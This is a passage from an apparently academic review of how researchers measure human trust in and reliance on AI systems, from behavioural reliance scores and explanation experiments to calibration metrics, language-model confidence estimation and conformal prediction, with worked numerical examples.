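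Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, add that even a rating that predicted reliance perfectly would not show whether that reliance was appropriate. Someone may trust an AI highly because it tends to agree with her, and follow it whether it is right or wrong. Someone else may trust it little but have to use it. A researcher would have to compare each person's decisions with the correct answers, case by case, to tell whether the reliance was appropriate.

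The ratings in the study by Scharowski and colleagues look well founded, since people trusted the accurate chatbot more than the one that called the sky brown. But no one could have known this from the completed questionnaires alone, because the evidence that the second chatbot deserved its low ratings was in the video.

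## Measuring reliance by what people do

Reliance is behaviour, so researchers can record it without asking people how they feel, which avoids the wording problems of questionnaires. In the milk plant, they recorded how long operators left the pump on automatic and how often operators adjusted it by hand.

### Controllers and alarms

Time on automatic is a sensible measure for a machine that acts continuously, such as a pump controller. An alarm is silent most of the time, and its silence is also information. Joachim Meyer, in *Conceptual Issues in the Study of Dynamic Hazard Warnings* (2004), distinguished compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which means carrying on when it doesn't. Most other researchers use "reliance" for both. A researcher can measure compliance by how often or how quickly operators respond to alarms, and reliance in Meyer's sense by how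 rarely they check the plant while the alarm is silent.

How much people rely on a system's alarms and how much they rely on its silence can reasonably differ a lot. Suppose an alarm system makes 10,000 checks, 100 of which have a real fault. The alarm sounds for 90 of the faults and for 5% of the other 9,900 checks, or 495 false alarms. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are real, while 10 of the 9,415 silent checks miss a fault, about one in a thousand. An operator could sensibly rely on the silence almost completely and still look for a fault before shutting down the plant because of an alarm.

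In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley found that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. They were testing the idea that false alarms reduce only compliance, and missed faults only reliance. Similarly, a false display in the milk plant could make operators trust a pump's control less.

The autopilot's position alarm stayed silent the whole time the *Royal Majesty* was drifting, and the officers carried on. This is reliance in Meyer's sense. Someone counting the officers' responses to alarms would have found nothing wrong.

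### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

Most experiments with AI since about 2018 have studied systems that give advice and leave the decision to a person. Researchers measure reliance on these systems by comparing the advice with what the person decides, because there is no automatic mode whose use they could time.

The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the advice. The switch rate is the share of decisions that people change after seeing the advice. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found each measure in eight of them.

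For numerical answers, researchers can use the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final answer}-\text{first answer}}{\text{advice}-\text{first answer}}$$

If someone first values a house at £300,000, sees an AI estimate of £400,000, and settles on £350,000, the weight of advice is 0.5. It would be 0 if they had kept their first figure and 1 if they had adopted the AI's. The measure is undefined when the first answer equals the advice, because the formula then divides by zero.

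None of these measures depends on the right answer. If the house was really worth £310,000, the AI's advice increased the person's error from £10,000 to £40,000, but the weight of advice is still 0.5.

### Answering twice

Agreement can also have different causes. If a doctor and an AI both report a fracture, the AI may have persuaded her, or she may have seen the fracture herself. To tell these apart, researchers borrowed the judge-advisor system from studies of human advisers. The person (the judge) answers alone, sees the advice, and then answers again. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used this kind of method.

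The main drawback of asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice is that many people at work see the advice immediately. Giving a first answer might make people think harder, or make them reluctant to change their minds. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues compared the two procedures by asking people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. They found no clear difference in accuracy between people who saw the AI's prediction immediately and people who made their own first, but they tested only this one task.

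*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) used the first answers to define two scores. The scores exclude cases in which the first answer and the advice agree, because a person who keeps that answer may have relied on either the AI or themselves, and a person who changes it has relied on neither.

- Relative AI reliance covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of these in which the person adopted the correct advice.
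- Relative self-reliance covers cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person kept the right answer.

Both scores would be 1 for someone who always chose correctly between the AI's answer and their own.

Take an invented example of 100 yes-or-no decisions:

| Who was right at first | Cases | Final answer matched the AI | Final answer was right |
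|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Only the person | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Both | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 85 | 75 |

Agreement is 85%. Relative AI reliance is 30/40, or 0.75, and relative self-reliance is 5/20, or 0.25. The AI's advice raised the person's accuracy from 60% to 75%, but the AI alone would have been right 80% of the time.

The agreement rate makes the AI look more influential than it was, because in 40 of the 85 cases the person had already given the same answer. The same 85% agreement could also have produced very different accuracy. The person accepted the AI's answer in 45 of the 60 disagreements. Final accuracy would have been 95% if those 45 had included all 40 cases in which the AI was right, but 65% if they had included all 20 in which it was wrong.

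An older method also counts cases where the person's initial answer already matched the advice. By that method, the person followed 70 of the 80 pieces of correct advice, or 88%. The score of 0.75 better measures the person's willingness to change a wrong answer.

The two scores in the example add up to 1, which means the person could not tell good advice from bad. When the person and the AI disagreed, the person followed correct advice 75% of the time (30 of 40) and wrong advice 75% of the time (15 of 20). Someone who followed the AI in a random three-quarters of the disagreements would, on average, get the same scores and the same final accuracy. A sum above 1 is a sign that someone can tell good advice from bad, which Lee and See would call resolution.

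### Two hundred people and fake hotel reviews

Schemmer and colleagues tried out their scores in an experiment with 200 people and analysed the data from 199. Each person judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, before and after seeing an AI's advice. For half the people, the screen also highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. The AI was normally right about 86% of the time, but the researchers chose reviews on which it was right exactly half the time. They did not tell participants how accurate the AI was.

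| | Advice only | Advice and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Trust in the AI (out of 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |

Schemmer and colleagues took the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice. This is doubtful, because people adopted nearly the same share of the correct advice (29.6%) as of the wrong advice (28.1%). They mostly kept their first answers whether the advice was right or wrong.

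The highlighted words may have helped, since with them people adopted 38.9% of the correct advice and 30.6% of the wrong advice, a larger gap than without them. Schemmer and colleagues argue that people weren't simply following the AI more, because relative self-reliance did not fall significantly. But their test statistic implies that the true fall could have been as large as ten percentage points, about as much as relative AI reliance rose. That rise was only just significant (p = 0.05).

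Trust ratings were almost the same in both groups, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the change in behaviour.

### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

In the invented example, 15 of the person's 25 mistakes came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they relied on the AI too much. But they would have been right more often if they had always accepted the advice, which suggests that they relied on it too little. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found the same contradiction in the literature. They also objected to treating all wrong choices as equally bad, because when the AI and the person are about equally likely to be right, it hardly matters whose answer the person picks.

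They first calculate the reliance level, which is how often a person follows the AI when the two disagree. In the example this is 45/60, or 75%. They then compare the person's results with those of an imaginary rational decision-maker, who sees the same information and chooses between the same two answers, but knows how likely each is to be right.

| Symbol | Whose decisions | Accuracy in the example |
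|---|---|---|
| $R_\varnothing$ | The AI's or the person's alone, whichever is better | 80% |
| $R$ | The rational decision-maker's | 100% |
| $R^m$ | The rational decision-maker's, if she must follow the AI as often as the person did | 95% |
| $B$ | The person's, with the AI's advice | 75% |

The difference between $R$ and $R_\varnothing$ is the most that anyone could gain from combining the two sets of answers, here 20 points. Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for two kinds of loss:

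$$\text{reliance loss}=\frac{R-R^m}{R-R_\varnothing}=\frac{100-95}{20}=0.25$$

$$\text{discrimination loss}=\frac{R^m-B}{R-R_\varnothing}=\frac{95-75}{20}=1$$

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The rational decision-maker would follow it in 40 of the 60 disagreements, or 67%, so the person followed it slightly too often and lost 5 points. Discrimination loss comes from following the AI in the wrong cases, and the person lost another 20 points this way. A warning to trust the AI less would recover at most the 5 points.

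The figure of 100% generously assumes that the available information reveals who is right in every case. Suppose the person can only sort the 60 disagreements into two kinds of 30 cases each. The AI is right in 27 cases of the first kind and 13 of the second. The rational decision-maker would follow the AI in the first kind and the person in the second, and would be right 84% of the time. If she had to follow the AI in 45 of the disagreements, she would be right 82% of the time. Reliance loss is now 2 points and discrimination loss is 7. Following the AI in the wrong cases is still the bigger problem, but the person could have improved by at most 9 points, not 25.

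A fair benchmark is hard to choose with real data, because no two reviews or court cases are identical. Guo and colleagues therefore calculated a generous benchmark, which treats every case as unique, and a cautious one, which groups similar cases. They applied the method to three published experiments and reached the same conclusions with both benchmarks.

### What explanations did

Many experiments had found that people make better decisions when an AI explains its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that these experiments had a weakness, because the AI alone would have done better than the people it was helping. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with the AI, but the AI alone scored 87.0%. With a gap this large, anything that makes people follow the AI more will raise their accuracy, even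 if they understand nothing about its mistakes.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers, though many did not pass the screening. Participants judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Everyone who had its help saw its recommendation and how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in a review or a short argument for an answer.

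On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. They were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the recommended answer. On all three tasks, people with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their results further.

The explanations did change people's behavior. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, it made them 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on the book reviews were easy to spot, so people learned to ignore its advice.

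An unchanged average can hide large effects of this kind. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews and wrong on eight. If an explanation made people one percentage point more accurate on the 42, it could make them about five points less accurate on the eight without changing the average.

People's opinions of the help were also a poor guide to its value. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw explanations written by a researcher found the AI helpful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but the first group's decisions were not significantly better.

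Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the logic questions and found that people did follow the AI more than was best, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. To reduce this loss, an explanation would have to help people recognize which questions the AI gets wrong.

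Later experiments also found that explanations changed how much people follow the AI, but there was less evidence that people chose better. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance by between 0.3% and 32.9% compared with explanations that highlighted features (99% confidence interval). Explanations with examples also lowered relative self-reliance by between 1.0% and 24.6% compared with no explanation (95% confidence interval). Both intervals are wide, so the effects could be anywhere from trivial to large.

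*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that plain-language explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that was not reliable. The effect of explanations on how often people followed the AI also did not differ reliably between correct and wrong advice. When an AI is right more often than not, following it more raises the appropriate reliance score.

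### Are people with AI better than either alone?

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two did better alone. In Guo and colleagues' terms, $B$ was usually below $R_\varnothing$, as in the invented example.

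When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together did better than either alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone. One experiment included both situations. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. On pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task may also be better at judging when to trust their own answer.

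Combinations of people and AI did worse on decision tasks than on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, but only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks. The experiments also predate most research on chat assistants, so −0.23 is a poor estimate for current systems. If AI has become better than people at more tasks since 2023, the average for decisions may now be worse, unless people have also learned to defer to it.

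A 2026 review by Raees and Papangelis covers 22 experiments, the latest from 2025. Changing the system or the procedure improved appropriate reliance in seven studies, made it worse in five, and had no clear effect in six. The more successful changes included making people think before they accept advice and giving them a second opinion. Twenty of the 22 experiments used participants without special expertise, and seven used a simulated AI.

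In *Human Trust in AI*, Irlenbusch (2026) surveyed economic experiments from 2020 to 2026, in which participants usually had money at stake. He concluded that people have no general tendency to avoid AI or defer to it. He also warned that rejecting good advice is not always a mistake, since some people have principled reasons for wanting to decide for themselves. An accuracy score would count their refusal as underreliance.

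### People who supervise coding agents

Participants in these experiments had to respond to every piece of advice, whereas the plant operators could let the machine work and step in when they wanted to. People who use coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files and run commands to complete a programming task, have the same choice as the operators. They can approve each action or let the agent act without asking, and they can interrupt it at any time.

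Anthropic, the company that makes the coding agent Claude Code, published data on this choice in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (February 2026). New users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions behind them, this rose to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work that the agent does after one instruction.)

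Experienced and new users seem to supervise the agent differently, which is also Anthropic's explanation for these results. Users who approve each action have little need to interrupt, because they can reject an action before it happens, whereas users who have switched on automatic approval can stop the agent only by interrupting. If automatic approval and interruptions were both simple measures of trust, the results would mean that experienced users trust the agent both more and less than new users do.

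| | Operator in the milk plant | User of a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the machine to work | Pump on automatic | Automatic approval |
| Stepping in | Switching to manual control | Interrupting |
| Checking each action first | Not possible | Approving actions one by one |
| Machine asks for help | No | Yes |
| Evidence of a fault | Temperature and flow, within minutes | A failed test, or a bug that nobody notices for months |

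On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as users interrupted it (fourth row). A user who doesn't interrupt may therefore expect the agent to ask when it is unsure, not to be right every time.

The logs have an advantage over most experiments because they record people doing their own work with real consequences. But nobody set the faults in advance, so it is unclear whether 9% is too many interruptions or too few. If the agent goes wrong in ten of 100 turns, a user who stops nine of the bad turns has the same interruption rate as one who stops nine good turns. The experienced users may also differ from the new ones in ways other than experience. People who disliked the agent probably stopped using it long before their 750th session, and those who stayed may give it different tasks. Following the same people over time, and checking a sample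 of the work they accepted, would help with both problems.

A laboratory experiment gives some reason to doubt that approving actions leads to well-founded trust. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying by credit card or planning a trip. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. Different groups could take part in the planning, the execution, both or neither. Participants' involvement could correct bad plans and errors in execution, although for some tasks it made the plan worse. It didn't make their trust match the quality of the results. The researchers think this was because the agent's plans looked plausible even when they were wrong. So a log full of approvals could come from someone who checked every action or from someone who found every action plausible.

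### Eye movements and other bodily signals

Some researchers record bodily signals instead of decisions. In a 2016 driving simulator study, Sebastian Hergeth and colleagues tracked the eyes of 35 people in a highly automated car while they did another task. Drivers who reported more trust in the car checked on it less often, much as the milk plant operators watched a trusted pump less. In 2018, Kumar Akash and colleagues used brain activity and the electrical conductance of the skin to classify people as trusting or distrusting a sensor, with about 71% accuracy. Researchers can record such signals from second to second without interrupting the person. But a difficult task can also make someone's palms sweat, and a driver may look away from the road because she is tired. Bodily signals are therefore most useful alongside records of what people decide, and researchers need to compare both with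 how well the machine was working.

### One count for several things

Benk and Sokol complain that researchers use how often people agree with an AI to measure both trust calibration and appropriate reliance. Some researchers also use it to measure trust. According to Guo and colleagues, Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan measured trust by how often people accepted the AI's recommendations. This is reasonable under Irlenbusch's definition of trust in AI as reliance under vulnerability and uncertainty. Researchers who follow Lee and See in treating trust as an attitude need evidence that accepting recommendations reflects that attitude.

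In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they were more willing to rely on an AI system followed its advice more often, with a correlation of 0.425. But their answers accounted for only 18% of the variance in how often they followed it. Schemmer and colleagues found that highlighted words changed what people did without changing how much they said they trusted the AI. How often people follow an AI's advice is therefore a weak measure of how much they trust it.

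The agreement rate is a somewhat better measure of reliance, provided the researcher counts only cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed. It does not measure appropriate reliance, because an agreement rate of 85% can occur with final accuracy anywhere from 65% to 95%.

Researchers need even more information to judge whether trust is calibrated. Agreeing with an AI 85% of the time could reflect too much trust if the AI is right 60% of the time, or too little if it is right 99% of the time. Irlenbusch defines trust behaviourally, but he also says that nobody can infer calibration from use or acceptance alone. Researchers can learn more from a version of Jacovi and Miller's causal test, in which they change how good the AI is and see whether agreement changes too, but this still does not show whether the level of reliance is appropriate.

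The criticism is mostly right, but the problem did not begin with AI. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) traces it to a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke, who defined trust calibration as the relation between a user's reliance and a system's reliability. Bauhs and Cooke gave people information about an expert system, a program that gives advice in a specialist field. The information brought people's confidence in the system closer to its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. If they had counted only how often people took the advice, Bauhs and Cooke would have concluded that the information made almost no difference.

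## Tests of the system: calibration, uncertainty and faithfulness

An engineer could have found out without a questionnaire that one of the chatbots in Scharowski and colleagues' study was unreliable, by asking it a hundred questions and counting the wrong answers. Machine learning researchers mostly test models this way, without users, and over the past ten years many have described such tests as being about trust.

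### How machine learning took up the word

The best-known early example is *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), by Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin. It introduced LIME, a method for explaining a single prediction by any classifier. To explain how a model classified a text, LIME repeatedly deletes random words from the text, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple formula that gives each word a weight. The words with the largest weights form the explanation.

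Ribeiro and colleagues distinguished between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. Both definitions involve a user, but one of their main experiments replaced people with simple computer programs that simulated users. The researchers labelled a random quarter of the words untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if deleting those words changed it. The simulated users then had to identify the untrustworthy predictions using only the explanations. With LIME's explanations, they scored above 90% on a standard measure of accuracy. This showed that the explanations contained the information needed to identify untrustworthy predictions, but not whether a person would notice it or change how much they trusted the model.

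Ribeiro and colleagues also tested people, showing 27 graduate students a classifier that used snow in the picture to tell wolves from huskies. Ten students trusted it before they saw the explanations, and three did afterwards.

Later benchmarks of trustworthiness usually tested models without human participants. *Calibrating Trustworthiness* (Coscia, Duwal and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list by Huang and colleagues that divides the trustworthiness of language models into eight dimensions: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency and accountability. A benchmark of this kind gives a model many test items and reports one score per dimension. Test questions can't measure accountability, which the list defines as an obligation to justify one's conduct to an authority, because that obligation falls on the company that runs the model. Huang and colleagues'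 own benchmark, TrustLLM, scores neither accountability nor transparency.

In medicine, researchers sometimes use "trust" itself for properties of the system. Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh (2026), in *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health*, promise to discuss metrics "for measuring trust and related parameters such as validity, fidelity, and diversity". One of their examples is a program that recognizes a person's activity from two motion sensors and becomes much less accurate if one of them fails. That is a good reason to trust the program less, but the loss of accuracy doesn't depend on whether anyone uses it. Using "trust" for an objective property is the opposite of the mistake Sheridan complained about in 2019, when he criticized papers that used "trustworthiness" for a subjective judgement.

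The mistake does little harm if readers know what the researchers measured, but someone who reads only that "the explanations increased trust" may not be able to tell whether people trusted the system more or the system scored higher on a test.

### Expected calibration error

A model that gives a probability with each answer is easier to use than one that only answers, provided the probabilities mean something. Expected calibration error is the usual measure of confidence calibration. A researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

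$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{mean confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers and $n_b$ is the number in bin $b$. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, and 48 of them (80%) are right. It gives the other 40 with 60% confidence, and 24 of them (60%) are right. Confidence differs from accuracy by 0.10 in the first bin and by 0 in the second, so the error is 0.60 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0 = 0.06.

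With so few answers, some of this could be luck. If the true accuracy in the second bin is 60%, the observed accuracy will typically differ from it by about 8 percentage points, so the perfect match is partly luck. The overconfidence in the first bin is probably real, because a model with a true accuracy of 90% there would rarely get only 48 of 60 answers right.

Chuan Guo and colleagues popularized the measure with *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). They found that newer image classifiers were more accurate than those of the 1990s but also more overconfident. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides the model's internal scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities. They chose this number using a separate set of examples with known answers, and a number above 1 makes the model less confident. On one set of images, temperature scaling reduced a 110-layer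 network's calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3% without changing any of its answers.

### Why zero error can be useless

The model in the example was right on 72 of the 100 questions. If it had attached a confidence of 72% to every answer, its expected calibration error would have been zero, but its users could not have told the 60 better answers from the 40 worse ones.

Weather forecasters dealt with this problem long ago. A forecaster who gives the average chance of rain every day is well calibrated and tells people nothing about tomorrow. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better. In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that it splits into three parts:

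$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(f_b-a_b)^2}_{\text{calibration}}-\underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(a_b-\bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

In this formula, group $b$ contains all the answers given with stated confidence $f_b$, $a_b$ is the share of them that were right, and $\bar a$ is the share right overall. The calibration term measures how far the stated confidence in each group is from the share of answers that were right, so lower is better. The resolution term measures how much the groups differ in accuracy, so higher is better. The last term depends only on overall accuracy.

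Four versions of the model can give the same 100 answers and differ only in the confidence they state. To compare how useful they are, suppose the user can instead ask a colleague who is right 70% of the time on any question. The user takes the model's stated confidence at face value and asks the colleague whenever it is below 70%.

| Confidence on the 60 and on the 40 answers | Expected calibration error | Calibration term | Resolution term | Brier score | Right answers with the colleague's help |
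|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.06 | 0.0060 | 0.0096 | 0.1980 | 76 |
| 72% and 72% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2016 | 72 |
| 80% and 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.0096 | 0.1920 | 76 |
| 73% and 71% | 0.086 | 0.0078 | 0.0096 | 0.1998 | 72 |

The overconfident model in the first row has a higher calibration error than the model in the second row, but it is more helpful. Its user keeps the 60 better answers, 48 of which are right, and asks the colleague about the other 40, getting about 28 more right answers. The second model's user never asks the colleague. The Brier score, unlike expected calibration error, ranks the two models correctly.

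The last row shows a weakness in how researchers usually calculate expected calibration error, which is with ten or fifteen bins of equal width. With ten bins, the answers with 73% and 71% confidence fall into the same bin, where the average confidence is 72.2% and the accuracy is 72%. The error drops from 0.086 to 0.002 because underconfidence in the more accurate group cancels overconfidence in the less accurate one.

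*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* describes an experiment in which instructor pilots used a neural network that helped them deal with ice on the aircraft. The experiment started from the premise that pilots who know only a system's overall reliability cannot decide case by case whether to follow its advice.

### Did the two kinds of calibration share an origin?

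Lee and See used the words "calibration" and "resolution" for trust, and Murphy's forecasting formula also separates the two. This overlap does not establish that trust researchers borrowed the terms from forecasting.

Some evidence suggests that they did. Murphy called the first term "reliability", which in human factors usually means how often a machine works. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff used his formula in 1977 to study people's judgements, and renamed that term "calibration". Fischhoff later took part in the Sarasota workshop. The diagrams are similar too. Lee and See plot trust against the automation's capability, and forecasters plot how often an event happened against its stated probability. Points on the diagonal show trust that matches capability in the first diagram and well-calibrated forecasts in the second.

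The evidence that the terms came from forecasting is circumstantial. Lee and See credit Muir (1987) and Lee and Moray (1994) with calibration of trust, and Marvin Cohen, Raja Parasuraman and Jared Freeman (1998) with resolution, but don't say where Cohen and colleagues found the term. A common source is still likely, because each word has closely related meanings in the two fields.

Lee and See also use "resolution" differently from Murphy. For Lee and See, resolution is poor when a large range of capability corresponds to a small range of trust. This is true of the model in the last row of the table, whose confidence differs by only 2 points where its accuracy differs by 20. Yet its resolution in Murphy's sense is as good as that of the first and third models, because it perfectly separates the better answers from the worse ones. In Murphy's formula, the narrow range is a calibration error.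 Lee and See's definition is more useful for someone who takes the confidence figures at face value. Murphy's better describes what a regular user could learn by keeping records, for example that an answer given with 73% confidence is probably right and one given with 71% needs checking.

Even researchers who knew the literatures on trust and on confidence calibration treated them as separate. *Trust vs. Confidence* (Adams, 2005), written for the Canadian defence department, examined whether the two could inform each other. In the confidence experiments, by Joseph Baranski and William Petrusic, people made a judgement, such as whether two lines were parallel, and then rated how certain they were that it was correct. Adams argued that such a rating concerns one specific judgement, draws on past frequencies and can be given when nothing is at stake, whereas trust requires something at stake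 and involves judging, beyond the evidence, what kind of agent the other party is.

Adams also quotes Muir's 1994 remark that confidence is a qualifier attached to a particular prediction and "is not synonymous with trust". For example, an operator who is 95% confident that a pump will fail within the hour has high confidence in her prediction but little trust in the pump.

The two kinds of calibration are most similar when a researcher asks users how often they expect a system to be right. The answers are probabilities, so the researcher can put them into Murphy's formula, as with a model's probabilities. This measures the accuracy of the users' beliefs about the system, which is only part of trust under Lee and See's definition.

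### Where a language model's confidence comes from

An image classifier produces a probability for each label, but a language model writes text, so it's less clear which number should count as its confidence. Uncertainty quantification methods estimate how likely an output is to be wrong.

The most direct way to measure a model's confidence is to use the probabilities it assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter "B" is a reasonable measure of confidence in answer B. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an expected calibration error of 0.007 on part of a multiple-choice exam before the further training that made GPT-4 a useful assistant, and 0.074 after it.

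For longer answers, token probabilities reflect uncertainty about wording as well as content. A model that is certain the capital of Australia is Canberra may still divide its probability among "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", so each answer looks uncertain. Some companies also do not reveal the probabilities.

Another method is to ask the model how confident it is. This works with any chatbot, but the number is just more text, and nothing guarantees that it corresponds to anything. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Long Phan and colleagues asked models very difficult academic questions and had them state their confidence. GPT-4o got about 3% of the answers right, and its calibration error was around 90 percentage points. (They used a version of the measure that squares the gaps before averaging them.)

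That result looks worse than it is, because Phan and colleagues kept only questions that leading models had failed. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence and gets 200 wrong. On those 200 alone, its accuracy is 0% and its calibration error is 80 points. The selection did not involve every model equally, and the models were surely overconfident, but the exam cannot measure how overconfident they were on ordinary questions. Models have since become much better at the exam.

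Adam Kalai and colleagues offered an explanation for such overconfidence in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 on average, which beats admitting ignorance. They proposed subtracting points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, the expected score of an answer with chance $p$ of being right is

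$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t$ at 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, and a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

OpenAI illustrated the argument with two of its models on a test of short factual questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Did not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

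Overall, o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but GPT-5-thinking-mini was right on 46% of the questions it answered, compared with 24% for o4-mini. Declining to answer is a crude form of resolution, since it separates the answers into two groups that differ in quality.

Training can directly improve the calibration of a model's stated confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Mehul Damani and colleagues gave a model one point for a right answer and subtracted the Brier score of its stated confidence. If an answer has chance $p$ of being right, stating exactly $p$ gives the highest expected reward, $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. This reward rises with $p$, so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Calibration improved a great deal, and accuracy did not fall.

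### Asking again, or asking another model

A researcher can also ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. In 2024, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published a version of this method, semantic entropy, in *Nature*. A language model groups answers that have the same meaning, and the researcher then measures how spread out the groups are:

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. Suppose that, in ten attempts, a model names Canberra seven times in different words, Sydney twice and Melbourne once. The entropy is 0.80. Treating all ten wordings as different answers would have given 2.30, the highest possible value, and would have made the model appear completely uncertain.

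Agreement among a model's answers measures consistency, which is only a rough guide to truth. A model that names Sydney all ten times has an entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged this and claimed to detect only arbitrary mistakes, which change from one attempt to the next. The method misses mistakes that a model learned from its training data, and these may be the ones that users are most likely to share.

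Ulmer (2024), in *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing*, trained a second model to predict how likely a language model's answer is to be right. The second model uses only the question and the answer, so it works even if the company behind the language model doesn't release probabilities. A single answer is either right or wrong, so Ulmer grouped similar questions and used the language model's accuracy in each group as the training target. The second model may then learn, for instance, that the first is good at geography and bad at sports records. But its estimates depend on the training questions and may be poor for topics they did not cover.

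### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction produces a list of possible answers instead of a single one and, unlike the methods so far, offers a guarantee about how often that list will include the right answer.

A researcher scores the model on 99 questions with known answers. Each score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so a high score means that the model did badly. The researcher sorts the scores from lowest to highest and picks the 90th. If that score is 0.85, the system lists, for every new question, all the answers to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.15.

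The list contains the right answer at least 90% of the time. This is because, if the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds however poor the model is, but if the model's probabilities are nearly useless, the lists will be so long that they are of little use.

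The guarantee holds only on average. If 60 of every 100 questions are easy and 40 are hard, the lists could contain the right answer for all of the easy questions but only 75% of the hard ones, and still reach 90% overall. Someone who mostly asks hard questions would then get lists that contain the right answer less than 90% of the time. The guarantee also fails when the new questions differ from the old ones. Similarly, a test set supports what Jacovi and Miller call extrinsic trust only if it resembles later use.

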